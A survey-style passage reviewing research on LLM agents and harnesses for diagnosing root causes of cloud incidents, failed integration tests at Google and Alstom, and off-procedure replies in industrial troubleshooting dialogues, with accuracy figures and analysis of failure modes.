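In one RCAtlas case, a web shop's inventory service had no running copies to forward requests to, much like the shipping service with the mismatched label. The inventory service raised no errors because it had stopped receiving requests. The evidence was in the log of the cart service, which could no longer reach it. The line "Connection refused (inventory:9090)" appeared 43 times before the fault and 609 times during it. Over the same periods, a routine message about product stock fell from 3,205 occurrences to none.

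A single line like this is weak evidence, because it also appeared while the shop was working. The change in the counts and the name "inventory" in the message together indicate the cause. The table shows what five harnesses, all running on GPT-6 Luna, did with this case.

| Harness | What it examined | First suspect |
|---|---|---|
| One call | A summary that included both counts | Inventory |
| SQL agent | Failing calls, then error logs, then inventory's requests | Inventory |
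| Codex | Every component before and during the fault | Inventory |
| Flow-of-Action | Measurements, incoming requests and calls, but no logs | Cart |
| mABC | The calls that each service received | Cart |

Flow-of-Action has 12 written procedures and picks one from a description of the fault. It had only the time of the incident, so it described the fault as a "microservice incident", which matched a general procedure with no step for reading logs. Only four of the 12 procedures have such a step. The cart had the most visible errors, and another part of the program accepted it as the answer in the first round.

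mABC follows calls downstream from an alert and inspects the requests that arrive at each service, so it can't recognise a service that has stopped receiving any. Two statistical methods failed for a similar reason. They rank measurements by how far they have risen, and inventory's falling request count came second to last out of 373.

The example is somewhat unfair to Flow-of-Action. Its original version receives the fault type with the alert, but Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have revealed part of the answer. The example also comes from the one data set on which Flow-of-Action did better than every other method, scoring 72% compared with 67% for Codex. It shows how a fixed procedure can miss decisive evidence, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

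As a broader measure, the researchers calculated the share of each program's model calls that happen regardless of what the model has found. This share was zero for the simple harnesses, 29% for RCA-Agent, 51% for Flow-of-Action and 100% for DecompRCA. Among the published agents, though, a higher share was not associated with lower accuracy.

The measure also counts the one-call harness as 0% and DecompRCA as 100%, although both make a single call on program-selected material. The more important difference between them is how much the program leaves out. DecompRCA passes on at most 15 suspects, and the true cause is among them in only 58% of cases. Selecting evidence by program therefore seems harmful mainly when the program discards evidence needed for the diagnosis.

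### Stronger models, repeated runs and more reasoning

Replacing GPT-6 Luna with GPT-6.1 Sol raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points with the SQL agent and Codex in the first of three runs. With the SQL agent, Sol queried only 12% of the components, compared with Luna's 21%, and reached the true cause earlier. Both models queried the true cause in nearly the same share of cases, so the gain came mostly from what Sol concluded from the data.

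Sol's main advantage over Luna was that it found the cause consistently. Luna's accuracy with Codex was 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs of the same 90 cases. With either the SQL agent or Codex, Luna solved about 85% of cases at least once, but it got about a third of all cases right in some runs and wrong in others. Sol's results varied this way in only 7–8% of cases, while its share of cases solved at least once was just 2 to 7 percentage points higher than Luna's.

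A run of Luna with Codex costs less than a cent, so an engineer could run it three times and treat disagreement among the answers as a reason to doubt them. Bi and colleagues did not test this, and it would not catch an error that the model repeats every time.

More reasoning effort helped much less than a stronger model. Raising Luna from its medium to its maximum setting, or Sol from medium to very high, improved the two agents' accuracy by 2 to 4 points but made runs take 1.5 to 4 times as long. With the SQL agent, Luna made more queries at the maximum setting but first looked at the true cause later than it did at medium. The most accurate single run, Sol with Codex at the very high setting, got 88.9% right and took nearly five minutes per case. At the medium setting, Sol with the SQL agent got 85.6% right and took 45 seconds per case.

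Some of the remaining errors may come from the data rather than the model or the harness. Three of the hardest cases had problems in the data, such as a faulty machine whose measurements showed no clear sign of the fault. When a whole machine was at fault, the agents mentioned it in 85–90% of runs but usually ranked a service or program on that machine first.

### Twelve pitfalls in one agent

Kim, Park and colleagues had already attributed such errors to the program around the model in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (2026). They ran RCA-Agent with five models on all 335 incidents of OpenRCA, an earlier benchmark with data from a telecom system, a bank and an online market. In RCA-Agent, a controller reasons about the incident and writes instructions, and an executor turns them into code, runs it and returns a summary. The agent's complete answer was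 right in only 3.9% to 12.5% of incidents, depending on the model.

The researchers used Claude Code to look for 12 kinds of failure, or pitfalls, in the 1,675 runs and checked its classifications themselves. The table covers the seven pitfalls in the agent's own reasoning and code. These seven partly overlap with Riddell and colleagues' 16 errors.

| Pitfall | All runs | Lowest model | Highest model |
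|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the data | 71.2% | 66.9% | 79.5% |
| Skipped a relevant measurement or component | 63.9% | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Mistook a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | 34.2% | 45.4% |
| Wrote code that failed | 27.2% | 1.8% | 65.5% |
| Relied on one type of telemetry | 26.9% | 12.2% | 39.3% |
| Analysed the wrong time window | 23.3% | 14.0% | 33.9% |
| Did not check a finding against other data | 18.6% | 11.9% | 35.4% |

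Three more pitfalls concern communication between the two parts: writing code that doesn't match the instruction, repeating a failed step, and misunderstanding what a result represents. The last two are running out of memory and running out of steps.

Code errors varied greatly between models, but the two most common pitfalls were frequent in all five. Kim and colleagues attribute these pitfalls to the shared harness, but the table alone doesn't establish that. The models could also share a weakness, or the incidents could be hard for any method. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the same model in different harnesses.

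In further experiments, describing the pitfalls in the prompt did not help Claude Sonnet 4, which acknowledged the warnings and then made the same mistakes. Asking it to consider every type of measurement made it look more widely, but it still misinterpreted what it found. Changing the program so that the controller could see the executor's code and full output worked better. Communication errors fell by 14 to 15 points in the two models that improved most, but the effect on diagnosis was small. GPT-5 mini, for example, went from no complete answers to two in a subset of 41 bank incidents.

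RCAtlas compares different models and different harnesses (the programs around the models), and its results support both explanations. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy was 32% in the RCA-Agent harness and 69% in Codex. Replacing Luna with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in RCA-Agent raised accuracy to 63%.

A model can also be a poor fit for the program around it. After two attempts, RCA-Agent's program discards any output longer than 16,384 tokens. Luna tends to print whole tables and lost 16% of its steps with the executor this way. This doesn't fully explain its low score, because Claude Haiku 5.5 lost only 3% and did about as badly.

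*Beyond Fault Localization* compared several harnesses and found that the mix of errors varied less between models in the same harness than between harnesses, so the harness seems to influence what kind of mistake an agent makes. Adding DiagGuard's checks without changing the model raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 points.

### Fault rules and a harmful instruction

Agents may also fail because they lack information about what particular faults look like on a particular system. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested this with GPT-5.2 on OpenRCA. They extracted unusual measurements once and gave every version of their system the same evidence, changing only the instructions.

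The original instructions had five steps: list the anomalies, group them, analyse each group, select a cause and reconsider the selection. The researchers then added rules about faults. To create them, they gave a model the correct answers for one installation of the online market, had it work backwards to the evidence, and turned the results into general rules. They tested the rules on 78 incidents from a second installation of the same market.

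| Instructions | Incidents solved |
|---|---|
| Five steps | 11 |
| Five steps, with rules written from fault and measurement names alone | 15 |
| Five steps, with hand-written rules | 19 |
| Five steps, with rules from past incidents | 28 |
| No fixed steps | 22 |
| No fixed steps, with rules from past incidents | 33 |

The rules from past incidents raised the score from 14% to 36%, and this gain remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Removing the five steps raised scores in all three comparisons, but the benefit is uncertain because the gain did not remain significant after correction and nearly all the results are from single runs.

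Much of the harm seems to have come from instructing the model to favour the earliest anomaly. Without that instruction, the system solved 19 incidents instead of 11, and its median error in estimating when the fault occurred fell from 700 seconds to 34. In OpenRCA, faults follow each other closely, so the first anomalies in a half-hour window may be left over from the previous fault. Riddell and colleagues' suggestion to start with the earliest alerts would probably have made these diagnoses worse.

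Seven of the 158 rules from past incidents contradict the earliest-first instruction, so part of their benefit may have come from undoing its damage. But the rules also raised the number solved from 22 to 33 when the instruction was absent. The evidence was the same with and without the rules, so the difference came from knowing how to interpret it.

### Evidence cards prepared by fixed rules

*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to Codex. In this system, the model never sees the raw telemetry and can't write code. Fixed rules compare each measurement with its normal behaviour that day and check for slow or failed calls and unusual bursts of log messages. They turn every anomaly into an evidence card that lists the component, starting time, supporting measurements and possible reasons. The model then examines the cards with a few read-only tools.

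One example concerns a failure in the telecom system between 04:00 and 04:30. The rules produced six cards:

- two databases with brief spikes in connections between about 04:01 and 04:03
- two slow containers, which are isolated programs that share a host machine with others
- two host machines with high processor use

Customer-facing service metrics began to worsen at 04:19, so the model dismissed the database spikes as too early. One container was 3.9 times slower than normal, and its processor use was very high from 04:19. Another container on the same machine was healthy, which suggested that the machine was not at fault. The model correctly blamed the slow container's processor. An instruction to favour the earliest anomaly would have pointed to the databases instead.

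EviRCA got 43.9% of OpenRCA incidents fully right with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 40.6% with Qwen3.7-Plus. With the same models, RCA-Agent and a method that sampled the telemetry scored at most 15.2%. RCA-Agent also used 15 to 26 times as much text per incident as EviRCA.

When EviRCA failed on a single-fault incident, the true component was missing from its evidence 22.5% of the time. More often, the model chose a component with a stronger anomaly (35%), the wrong reason (21%) or the wrong chain of effects (14%). On each of the three systems, both models failed on 81–87% of the incidents that at least one of them failed on. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguous evidence, whereas Kim and colleagues took similar failures across models as a sign of a faulty harness. Because both models ran in the same harness, their shared failures fit either explanation.

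The fixed rules have the same weakness that RCAtlas found in the published agents. If the rules miss a signal, the model can't go back to look for it. In 89.6% of the online market's network faults that EviRCA failed to diagnose, the evidence did not include the component at fault.

EviRCA's success doesn't contradict the finding that models do best when they are free to investigate, because Wang and colleagues compared it with RCA-Agent, which also did poorly in RCAtlas, and not with Codex. Bi and colleagues left EviRCA out because it needs a hand-written description of each system, but their one-call harness is fairly similar, since a program selects the evidence and the model reasons about it freely. That harness also beat RCA-Agent on every model. In RCAtlas, letting the model fetch more evidence helped further. With Luna, the one-call harness failed in all three runs on 26% of the cases,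 compared with 14–16% for the SQL agent and Codex.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, found a smaller difference when they kept the rest of the harness the same. On 375 cases, Qwen3.7-Plus identified the right component 85.4% of the time when it wrote its own Python analysis and 82.8% of the time with ready-made diagnostic tools. The ready-made tools took less than half as long. In some runs, the agent got the right answer from a tool but abandoned it after looking at more data. Adding the diagnostic tools to simpler ones helped three models but hurt the smallest, Qwen3-8B, which rarely used them. The best harness for one model may be a poor choice for another.

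### A harness that learns from past incidents

*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that more freedom would not have prevented. A general coding agent blamed a network error counter because it had jumped more than any other measurement. An engineer who knew the system would have ignored that counter, which is always noisy under load. The real cause was an overloaded container whose processor use had risen only modestly, but from almost nothing.

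Their system, OpsHarness, adds such knowledge to Codex or Claude Code in four stages:

1. It samples the telemetry and writes a profile of the system.
2. The agent diagnoses incidents with this profile and any lessons learned so far.
3. After each incident, an engineer marks the diagnosis right or wrong and supplies the actual cause. OpsHarness compares successful and failed investigations and proposes new rules, procedures or tools.
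4. It tests each proposal on the incidents it came from and on a separate set. It keeps a change only if the change improves accuracy or cost on the original incidents without making the separate set worse.

The researchers used the first 80% of incidents from OpenRCA and another benchmark, RCAEval, for learning and the remaining 20% for testing. The general agents alone averaged 36.1% correct across four models, while OpsHarness scored 41.4% before learning and 59.0% after it. Adding three similar past diagnoses to the prompt gave an accuracy of only 38.4%. Past reports also barely helped GPT-4.1 in CloudIR-Bench. General lessons seem more useful here than raw examples.

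The fourth stage was essential. In one cycle, after failing on several network faults, OpsHarness proposed giving more weight to network anomalies. This fixed those cases but caused it to misdiagnose processor and memory faults it had previously got right. In a test on a stream of incidents, accuracy in the final batch was 83% with the checks, 33% without them, and 43% for a version that learned nothing.

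Some of the gain could come from learning which components usually fail. In RCAEval, the faults affect only five services per system, so a random guess among those five is right 20% of the time. The separate check set has faults in the same few services, so it would not expose this shortcut. Huang and colleagues also tested OpsHarness on change-related anomalies at a large cloud company, where accuracy rose from 24% to 74%, but incidents recur there too. A test on faults in services that had never failed before would show how much OpsHarness has learned about diagnosis.

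### Why the reported accuracies differ

RCA-Agent appears in five of these studies, with scores from 4% to 63%. The figure for Gopal and Krishnan combines their results for the separate systems.

| Study | Incidents | Models | Answer required | RCA-Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | All 335 in OpenRCA | Five from 2025 | Complete | 4–12.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | All 335 in OpenRCA | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus | Complete | 13% |
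| Gopal and Krishnan | All 335 in OpenRCA | GPT-5.2 | Complete | 22% |
| Huang and colleagues | Last fifth of OpenRCA | Four from 2026 | Complete | 26–37% |
| Bi and colleagues | 90 in RCAtlas | Three from 2026 | Component only | 32–63% |

Differences in scoring explain part of the range. An OpenRCA question may require the component, the reason and the time of the fault, and an answer counts as wrong if any of these is wrong or the time is off by more than a minute. RCAtlas requires only the component and excludes cases without visible evidence. Huang and colleagues gave OpenRCA's three systems equal weight, which raises the average because the hardest system, the online market, has the most incidents.

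The choice of model explains another part of the difference, since the first three studies used the same incidents and strict scoring. Neither scoring nor model choice can explain the gaps between harnesses in RCAtlas, because every harness ran the same models on the same cases.

Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that a specialised agent's fixed design can still help a weaker model on familiar data but transfers badly. On OpenRCA, which RCA-Agent was designed for, the general agent scored clearly higher with GPT-5.5 (45% to 32%) and GLM-5.2 (46% to 37%). The two were about equal with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and RCA-Agent scored higher with DeepSeek-V4 (28% to 20%). On RCAEval, RCA-Agent averaged 5%, compared with 38% for the general agents. RCAtlas, which used newer models and many systems, fits this pattern.

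For current models, 87% is a fair estimate of how often a good harness identifies the right component when the telemetry contains evidence of the fault. Complete answers are much less reliable. The highest OpenRCA average in these studies is about 58%, from OpsHarness with GPT-5.5 after it learned from earlier incidents. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test the most expensive models, such as Claude Fable, so the current limit may be higher.

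It is still unclear whether prepared evidence is better than free investigation. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, EviRCA averages 48% across OpenRCA's three systems, weighted equally, while Huang and colleagues report 20% for Codex with DeepSeek-V4. The large gap favours prepared evidence, but the test incidents differ and the model versions may too. A fair test would compare a leading model given both EviRCA's cards and access to the raw telemetry with the same model given only the cards or only the telemetry.

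## Diagnosing failed software tests at Google

Auto-Diagnose, a Google tool, reads the logs of a failed software test and posts a short diagnosis for the developer. It resembles the one-call harness in RCAtlas, but its prompt contains strict rules against guessing. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts accepted 64 of 71 diagnoses. In the other seven cases, the test system had failed to save some of the logs. Nobody has tested how much the rules contributed to this result.

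### From a failed test to a posted diagnosis

An integration test checks that several programs, called components, work together as a system. Another program, the test driver, configures and starts the components and runs the checks. When a test fails, the developer first sees the driver's log, which often contains only a general error such as a timeout. To find the reason, the developer has to search the components' logs. A failing test has a median of 16 log files and 2,801 lines, and many of the errors in them are harmless because the system recovered. Developers told Google that a diagnosis often takes more than an hour and sometimes more than a day.

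Auto-Diagnose works in five steps:

1. When a test fails, a program collects the log lines from the driver and all the components, except for low-level debugging messages.
2. It merges the lines into one stream and sorts them by time, so that an error in one component appears near related events in the others.
3. It inserts the stream into a fixed prompt, along with details about the components.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model from 2025, writes the diagnosis. Its temperature, which here controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, is 0.1, so repeated runs give similar answers.
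5. A program turns the cited log lines into links and posts the diagnosis in Critique, the system in which Google's developers review each other's code.

Google did not train Gemini on these logs. Half of the diagnoses appeared within 56 seconds and 90% within six minutes.

### The rules against guessing

The prompt has eight steps. In the first five, the model surveys the logs, reads the details about the components, and inspects the test failure and the errors. In the sixth, it tries to reach a conclusion. In the seventh, it must judge whether it has enough information, under these rules:

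- If the logs show which component failed to start, use only that component's log lines for the conclusion.
- If that component has no log lines, draw no conclusion.
- Make no assumptions about the infrastructure of the system being tested.
- Never reach a conclusion about a component by guessing.

If the cause is still unclear, the eighth step tells the model to work out what else it needs. For example, if an error mentions a process whose log is missing, the model should ask for that log instead of naming a cause.

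The answer follows a fixed format that gives the conclusion, the steps of the investigation and the most relevant log lines, each with its file name, time and place in the code. This makes fabricated evidence easier to catch, because a developer can follow the link to see whether the line exists. Ziftci and colleagues do not mention an automatic check that the cited lines exist.

Some of the instructions could themselves cause errors. The fifth step instructs the model to give the "most likely cause" and to suspect a start-up setting that shares a keyword with the error message. If a component is set to use the "orders" database, its error will mention "orders" whether the setting is wrong or the database is down. The first rule could also make the model miss a cause in another component. If a service can't start because its database has crashed, the service's log may show only a refused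 connection, and the explanation will be in the database's log.

The prompt also sets no standard wording for an abstention, unlike the wind turbine workflow.

One instruction supplies local knowledge instead of a prohibition. It explains that every test log contains a message that the test stopped after an interrupt signal, and that this is normal. Ziftci and colleagues plan to filter out other harmless errors by removing error lines that also appear when the test passes. Khurana and Elumalai (2025), in *Automated Root Cause Analysis for Integration Test Failures*, propose a related method that compares each phase of a failed test with the same phase of an earlier run. Removing every matching line could remove useful evidence, though. In the RCAtlas inventory case, the decisive "Connection refused" line also appeared while the shop was healthy, but far less often.

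### The check of 71 diagnoses

Before the launch, Ziftci and colleagues ran Auto-Diagnose on 71 randomly selected failures from 39 teams. Three developers from the team that maintains the test infrastructure, each with at least five years of experience, assessed the diagnoses and met to settle their disagreements. They accepted 64 of the 71 diagnoses (90.1%). With a sample of this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 95%.

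A diagnosis passed if either its conclusion or any of its cited log lines gave accurate context for the root cause. A diagnosis with a wrong conclusion could therefore pass if it cited one relevant log line, so the share of correct conclusions may be lower than 90%.

The standard is lenient, but it measures something developers value. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) asked six practitioners at Westermo, a maker of network devices, to assess GPT-5.4's reports on two failed tests. The practitioners found the cited log lines useful even when they rejected the proposed cause. They also warned that a plausible wrong conclusion can keep affecting an investigation after the engineer has put the report aside. If you read in a report that something is normal, one said, "you might not even think about looking there".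 Scoring the conclusion and the log lines separately would be better.

The experts traced all seven rejected diagnoses to two bugs in Google's test infrastructure. In four cases, the infrastructure had not properly saved the test driver's log after the driver crashed. In the other three, it had not properly saved the log of a component that crashed. The experts attributed none of the seven to a misread log or faulty reasoning. These results are far better than those on CloudIR-Bench, probably because the cause of a failed test is usually somewhere in the logs.

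Ziftci and colleagues classify these seven cases by what was missing from the logs, but they do not report whether Auto-Diagnose invented a cause or asked for the missing log. Either answer would presumably have failed the check, although an invented cause could waste hours of a developer's time and asking for the log is what the prompt requires. The four cases without a driver log are also harder for the rules to catch, because the rules depend on knowing which component failed, and without that log there may be nothing to identify it.

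### When Auto-Diagnose asks for more logs

One developer the researchers interviewed had received a diagnosis asking for more information. "Doesn't it have all the logs?" the developer asked. One of the two infrastructure bugs had left Auto-Diagnose without some of them. Auto-Diagnose was right to abstain, and such answers helped Google find problems in its infrastructure, but this one gave the developer nothing to act on. A message such as "The payment component crashed and its log was not saved" would have been more useful.

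Ziftci and colleagues counted around 20 answers that requested missing logs. Auto-Diagnose had run 224,782 times by then, so this happened about once in 11,000 runs. In the earlier check, one failure in ten had a missing log. At that rate, Auto-Diagnose should have requested logs about 22,000 times.

Google may have fixed the bugs soon after the check, or the researchers may have counted only the requests that somebody noticed. More worryingly, the model may usually have named a cause despite the rules. Google could find out by using a program to compare the components in each test with the saved logs, then counting how often Auto-Diagnose gave a conclusion when a log was missing. The same program could write the message about the missing log, so Google wouldn't have to rely on the model to notice.

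### Accuracy and developers' feedback

Since May 2025, Auto-Diagnose has run automatically on integration tests that fail during code changes across Google. The published figures cover 52,635 different tests and 91,130 code changes by 22,962 authors. Reviewers can click "Please fix" on a diagnosis to ask the author to act on it, and authors can click "Helpful" or "Not helpful".

| Measure | Result | Basis |
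|---|---|---|
| Accepted by experts | 90.1% | 64 of 71 diagnoses |
| Helpfulness rate | 63% | 51 "Helpful" clicks out of 81 ratings by authors |
| Not-helpful rate | 5.8% | 30 "Not helpful" clicks out of 517, including 436 "Please fix" |

Only the first row measures accuracy. A reviewer who clicks "Please fix" wants the author to use the diagnosis but may not have checked it. These clicks make up 84% of the feedback and are the main reason the not-helpful rate is so low. Of the authors' own ratings, 37% were negative. Under Google's guideline, a tool may keep posting in Critique if its not-helpful rate stays below 10%, so the decision to count "Please fix" matters a good deal. However, Google applies the same formula to every tool, and Auto-Diagnose ranks 14th out of 370 on the helpfulness rate, which excludes "Please fix".

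Ziftci and colleagues plausibly suggest that the helpfulness rate is lower than the accuracy because people are more likely to report bad experiences than good ones. A correct diagnosis can also be unhelpful. One developer wanted a fix rather than a summary. Practitioners at Westermo saw little value in reports on simple or familiar failures and expected more value from reports on unfamiliar ones.

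Developers left feedback at a rate of only 0.23%, so the ratings may not be representative. The 11 people interviewed had all clicked one of the feedback buttons. Several were pleased, including one who read the diagnosis during a review and went straight back to the editor to make the change.

### Train control logs at Alstom

A study of railway software produced a much lower score. Hermawan, Bucaioni and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in Train Control Software*, gave seven models 15 logs from failed tests at the train maker Alstom in Sweden. The tests ran on a simulated train. The models had to label the cause of each failure as misconfiguration, signal timeout, aborted test, expired bug fix or unknown. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the label that the researchers and Alstom's experts had assigned.

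Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental got 10 of the 15 right. No other model got more than five. OpenAI's o3-mini got one, fewer than the three expected from random guessing.

The researchers also rated each model's reasoning from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the experts' thinking. The explanations from o3-mini averaged 3.93, the second-highest score, even though 14 of its 15 answers were wrong. At least on this scale, a high rating for reasoning is weak evidence that the answer is right.

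In one log, the last entry shows the test starting to wait up to ten seconds for a signal. A model concluded that the signal had not arrived in that time and answered "signal timeout". It had invented the timeout, since no line shows that the ten seconds had passed. A log with a real timeout included the entry "Returned after 10050 ms". The correct label for the first log was that the test had been aborted, and the log's total test duration of zero was a clue to this.

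Requiring a log line to support every conclusion might have prevented this error. The Alstom prompt included "unknown" as a possible answer, but its request for the "most likely root cause" encourages a guess.

The differences between the two studies make it impossible to rank the systems by their scores:

| | Google | Alstom |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 71 from 39 teams | 15 from one company |
| Input | Logs from the driver and all components, with component details | One simplified log per test |
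| Answer | Free text with log lines | One of five labels |
| Correct if | The conclusion or any cited line gives accurate context | The label matches exactly |
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, the best of seven |
| Score | 90.1% | 66.7% |

Grading was more lenient at Google, where a relevant log line could make up for a wrong conclusion. At Alstom, a wrong label scored zero however good the reasoning was. But Alstom's task was easier in one respect, because a random guess among five labels is right 20% of the time.

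"Root cause" also has a different meaning in the two studies. "Signal timeout" is a complete answer at Alstom, but at Google a timeout is often the general error that the developer sees first, and the task is to find out what caused it.

The choice of model probably doesn't explain the gap, because Pro is the more capable of the two Gemini models. Chance could explain part of it, because with only 15 logs, Gemini's true accuracy at Alstom could be anywhere from about 42% to 85%.

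A 2026 follow-up, *Let's Read the Log*, tested nine models on Alstom logs, and the best score was again 66.7%. Models did not reliably predict the cause when a log was too long for them to process at once, which left them without part of the log.

### Whether the rules prevent invented causes

Neither study isolates the effect of its prompt. Ziftci and colleagues revised their prompt several times after reading the model's answers, but they report no comparison with a version without the rules. Hermawan and colleagues used the same prompt for all seven models.

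Bui, Grintz and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management in CI/CD*. They studied 76 failures in the automated process that builds, tests and releases SAP HANA, a business database. Jobs in this process start other jobs, and GPT-4o had to follow the chain to the last one that failed. The prompt told it to answer "No failed downstream job found" when there were no more failed jobs to find. In 10 of the 76 cases, it reached the last job and then guessed another that did not exist.

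These guesses disappeared after the researchers added a description of the process and of the log lines that name a job. Permission to abstain had not been enough to stop this model, which is now old, from guessing.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o proposed an exact solution to 13 of the 76 failures with no added knowledge, 40 with engineers' instructions and 70 with records of past failures. The database of past failures included every distinct failure in the test, so the last figure doesn't show how well the model would handle new ones. The model also sometimes added incorrect steps, although the prompt told it to follow the recorded solutions exactly. Google's model may likewise violate the prohibitions it is given.

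*LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) kept the prompt the same and varied how much of the log the model received. The test covered 35 failures from public software projects, three models and 11 ways of preparing the log. The method that shortened logs the most, to about 800 tokens on average, led to confident wrong diagnoses in 13% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% for the other ten methods. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 started from the same short logs but could search the full ones, it made this error in 2 of the 35 cases. The benchmark is small, and a single person checked its AI-written answer key. Still, the results suggest that Auto-Diagnose's accuracy may come more from collecting all the logs than from forbidding guesses.

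Google could test the rules by running Auto-Diagnose on the same 71 failures with and without them. For the failures that Auto-Diagnose got right, Google could then delete the log lines that reveal the cause and run both versions again. The rules would be helping if they led to fewer invented causes in the second test, and any extra abstentions they caused in the first would be a drawback.

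## Faults that the repair procedure does not cover

Google's prompt tells the model not to guess. A maintenance department can instead give the model a written repair procedure and tell it to suggest only steps from it. When researchers tried this with ten older models, the models rarely made up a step. But when a technician reported something the procedure didn't cover, the models often chose a step from the procedure that didn't fit. Raj's Plant Memory, the rice mill system, limits a model to facts from past work orders, each marked as checked or unchecked. Both methods make an answer easy to trace to a document, but the answer can still be wrong.

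### Flowcharts turned into dialogues

*DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) is based on 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a consumer goods manufacturer. The flowcharts have 31 steps on average and cover problems such as drifting conveyor belts and badly calibrated inspection cameras. The researchers removed the company's details, and the company's experts confirmed that the branches were unchanged.

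Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote a technician's lines for several routes through each flowchart. It also wrote a second version with the typos and clipped phrases of real maintenance notes. The researchers then copied each dialogue and inserted replies that the current step did not cover. This produced 838 pairs of dialogues with 1,654 off-procedure replies. The table gives the paper's example of each type of reply, with a suitable response added.

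| Type | Share | Current step | Technician's reply | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap: a symptom with no branch | 50.5% | Check incoming parts for a burr (a rough edge) | There is a new scoring mark on the guide rail | Ask whether the parts had the burr, and have someone look at the mark |
| Undocumented malfunction: a specific fault with no branch | 29.7% | Is the part correctly placed on the insert? | The part is, but the insert is cracked | Stop and report the crack |
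| Unrelated question | 19.8% | Are the correct end stops mounted? | Where are the updated lockout-tagout procedures? | Refer to the safety documents, then return to the step |

Lockout-tagout procedures describe how to cut off and lock a machine's power before working on it. For all three types, the benchmark accepts a response if the model declines to name a step, directs the technician elsewhere, passes the problem on or asks for clarification.

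Each model received the whole flowchart as structured text. Real guides are often drawings, and *Procedural Knowledge Extraction from Industrial Troubleshooting Guides Using Vision Language Models* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and Emmanouilidis, 2026) describes extracting procedures from them by hand as laborious and error-prone. If the extraction loses a branch, a fault that the procedure covers will look like one it doesn't cover.

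### Four responses to a mark on the guide rail

Suppose the flowchart tells the technician to set the batch aside if the incoming parts have the burr, and otherwise to inspect the cutting tool. Another step in the flowchart is for realigning the guide rail. The technician replies that they have checked, but the guide rail has a scoring mark about 15 mm long that was not there last week.

The branches and responses here are made up, but the classifications follow the benchmark's definitions.

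| Response | Classification |
|---|---|
| "Inspect the cutting tool." | Forced mapping |
| "Realign the guide rail." | Forced mapping |
| "Polish the guide rail." | Fabrication |
| "The procedure doesn't cover a mark on the guide rail. Did the incoming parts have the burr? Please have someone look at the mark before you restart the machine." | Correct abstention |

A fabrication is a step that the procedure does not contain. Forced mapping means choosing a real step without any reason in the technician's reply. Choosing "Inspect the cutting tool" assumes that the incoming parts had no burr, although the technician did not say whether they did. "Realign the guide rail" shares two words with the reply, but choosing it means treating a scratch as an alignment problem.

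Forced mapping is harder to notice than fabrication because a technician who looks up the step will find it in the manual. Forced mapping also draws attention away from the mark, which might be where the burr comes from.

### Results by model and type of reply

The table shows how often each model chose the right next step after an ordinary reply, how often it correctly abstained after an off-procedure one, and how often it forced each type of reply into the procedure.

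| Model | Right next step | Correct abstention | Forced: coverage gap | Forced: malfunction | Forced: unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 81% | 24% | 12% | 0.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 70% | 74% | 31% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 72% | 37% | 17% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74% | 67% | 39% | 24% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83% | 66% | 43% | 23% | 3% |
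| Qwen3 235B | 74% | 65% | 42% | 26% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 75% | 58% | 51% | 36% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76% | 55% | 59% | 44% | 0.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 39% | 70% | 54% | 3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 27% | 78% | 66% | 43% |

Across all off-procedure replies, the rate of forced mapping ranged from 16% to 67% and the rate of fabrication from 2% to 9%. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest fabrication rate but forced 43% of the replies into the procedure, so a low fabrication rate does not show that a model can detect replies outside the procedure.

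Every model had the most trouble with coverage gaps. Gil de Avalle and colleagues attribute this to shared vocabulary, since a reply about a guide rail, unlike a question about safety documents, resembles the text of the procedure. That is plausible, but the three types of reply also differ in subject, and the paper does not compare replies of the same type that do and don't resemble the procedure.

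Some of the forced mappings may have been reasonable. Claude wrote the off-procedure replies using only the current step and its branches, and the automatic check covered only those branches, so a later step in the flowchart could address the reported symptom. Models were told to withhold a step only if the reply matched nothing in the whole flowchart. A model that jumped to the later step would therefore have been marked wrong for following its instructions.

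The cracked insert shows another problem. The technician confirms that the part is correctly placed, as the step asks, before mentioning the crack. A model that took the "yes" branch would be following the technician's answer, but it would give poor advice because it would ignore the crack. The technician also ends by saying that the crack is not "documented anywhere in this procedure", which makes abstaining easier.

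Claude Haiku 4.5 classified the responses. Its input included the list of steps but not which step the dialogue had reached. On 100 responses, its labels agreed well with the labels two human annotators settled on (kappa 0.79), and most disagreements were about whether a loosely worded response had chosen a step. The researchers estimate that such errors could shift a model's forced mapping rate by up to 9 percentage points without changing the models' ranking.

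### Following the procedure and recognising its limits

The two abilities don't seem to conflict. Llama 3.3 70B was best at both, and the scores have a slight positive correlation across the ten models (about 0.4, which could be chance). The models that abstained most were not refusing everything, since after a correct abstention, models declined a valid reply on the next turn at most 0.5% of the time.

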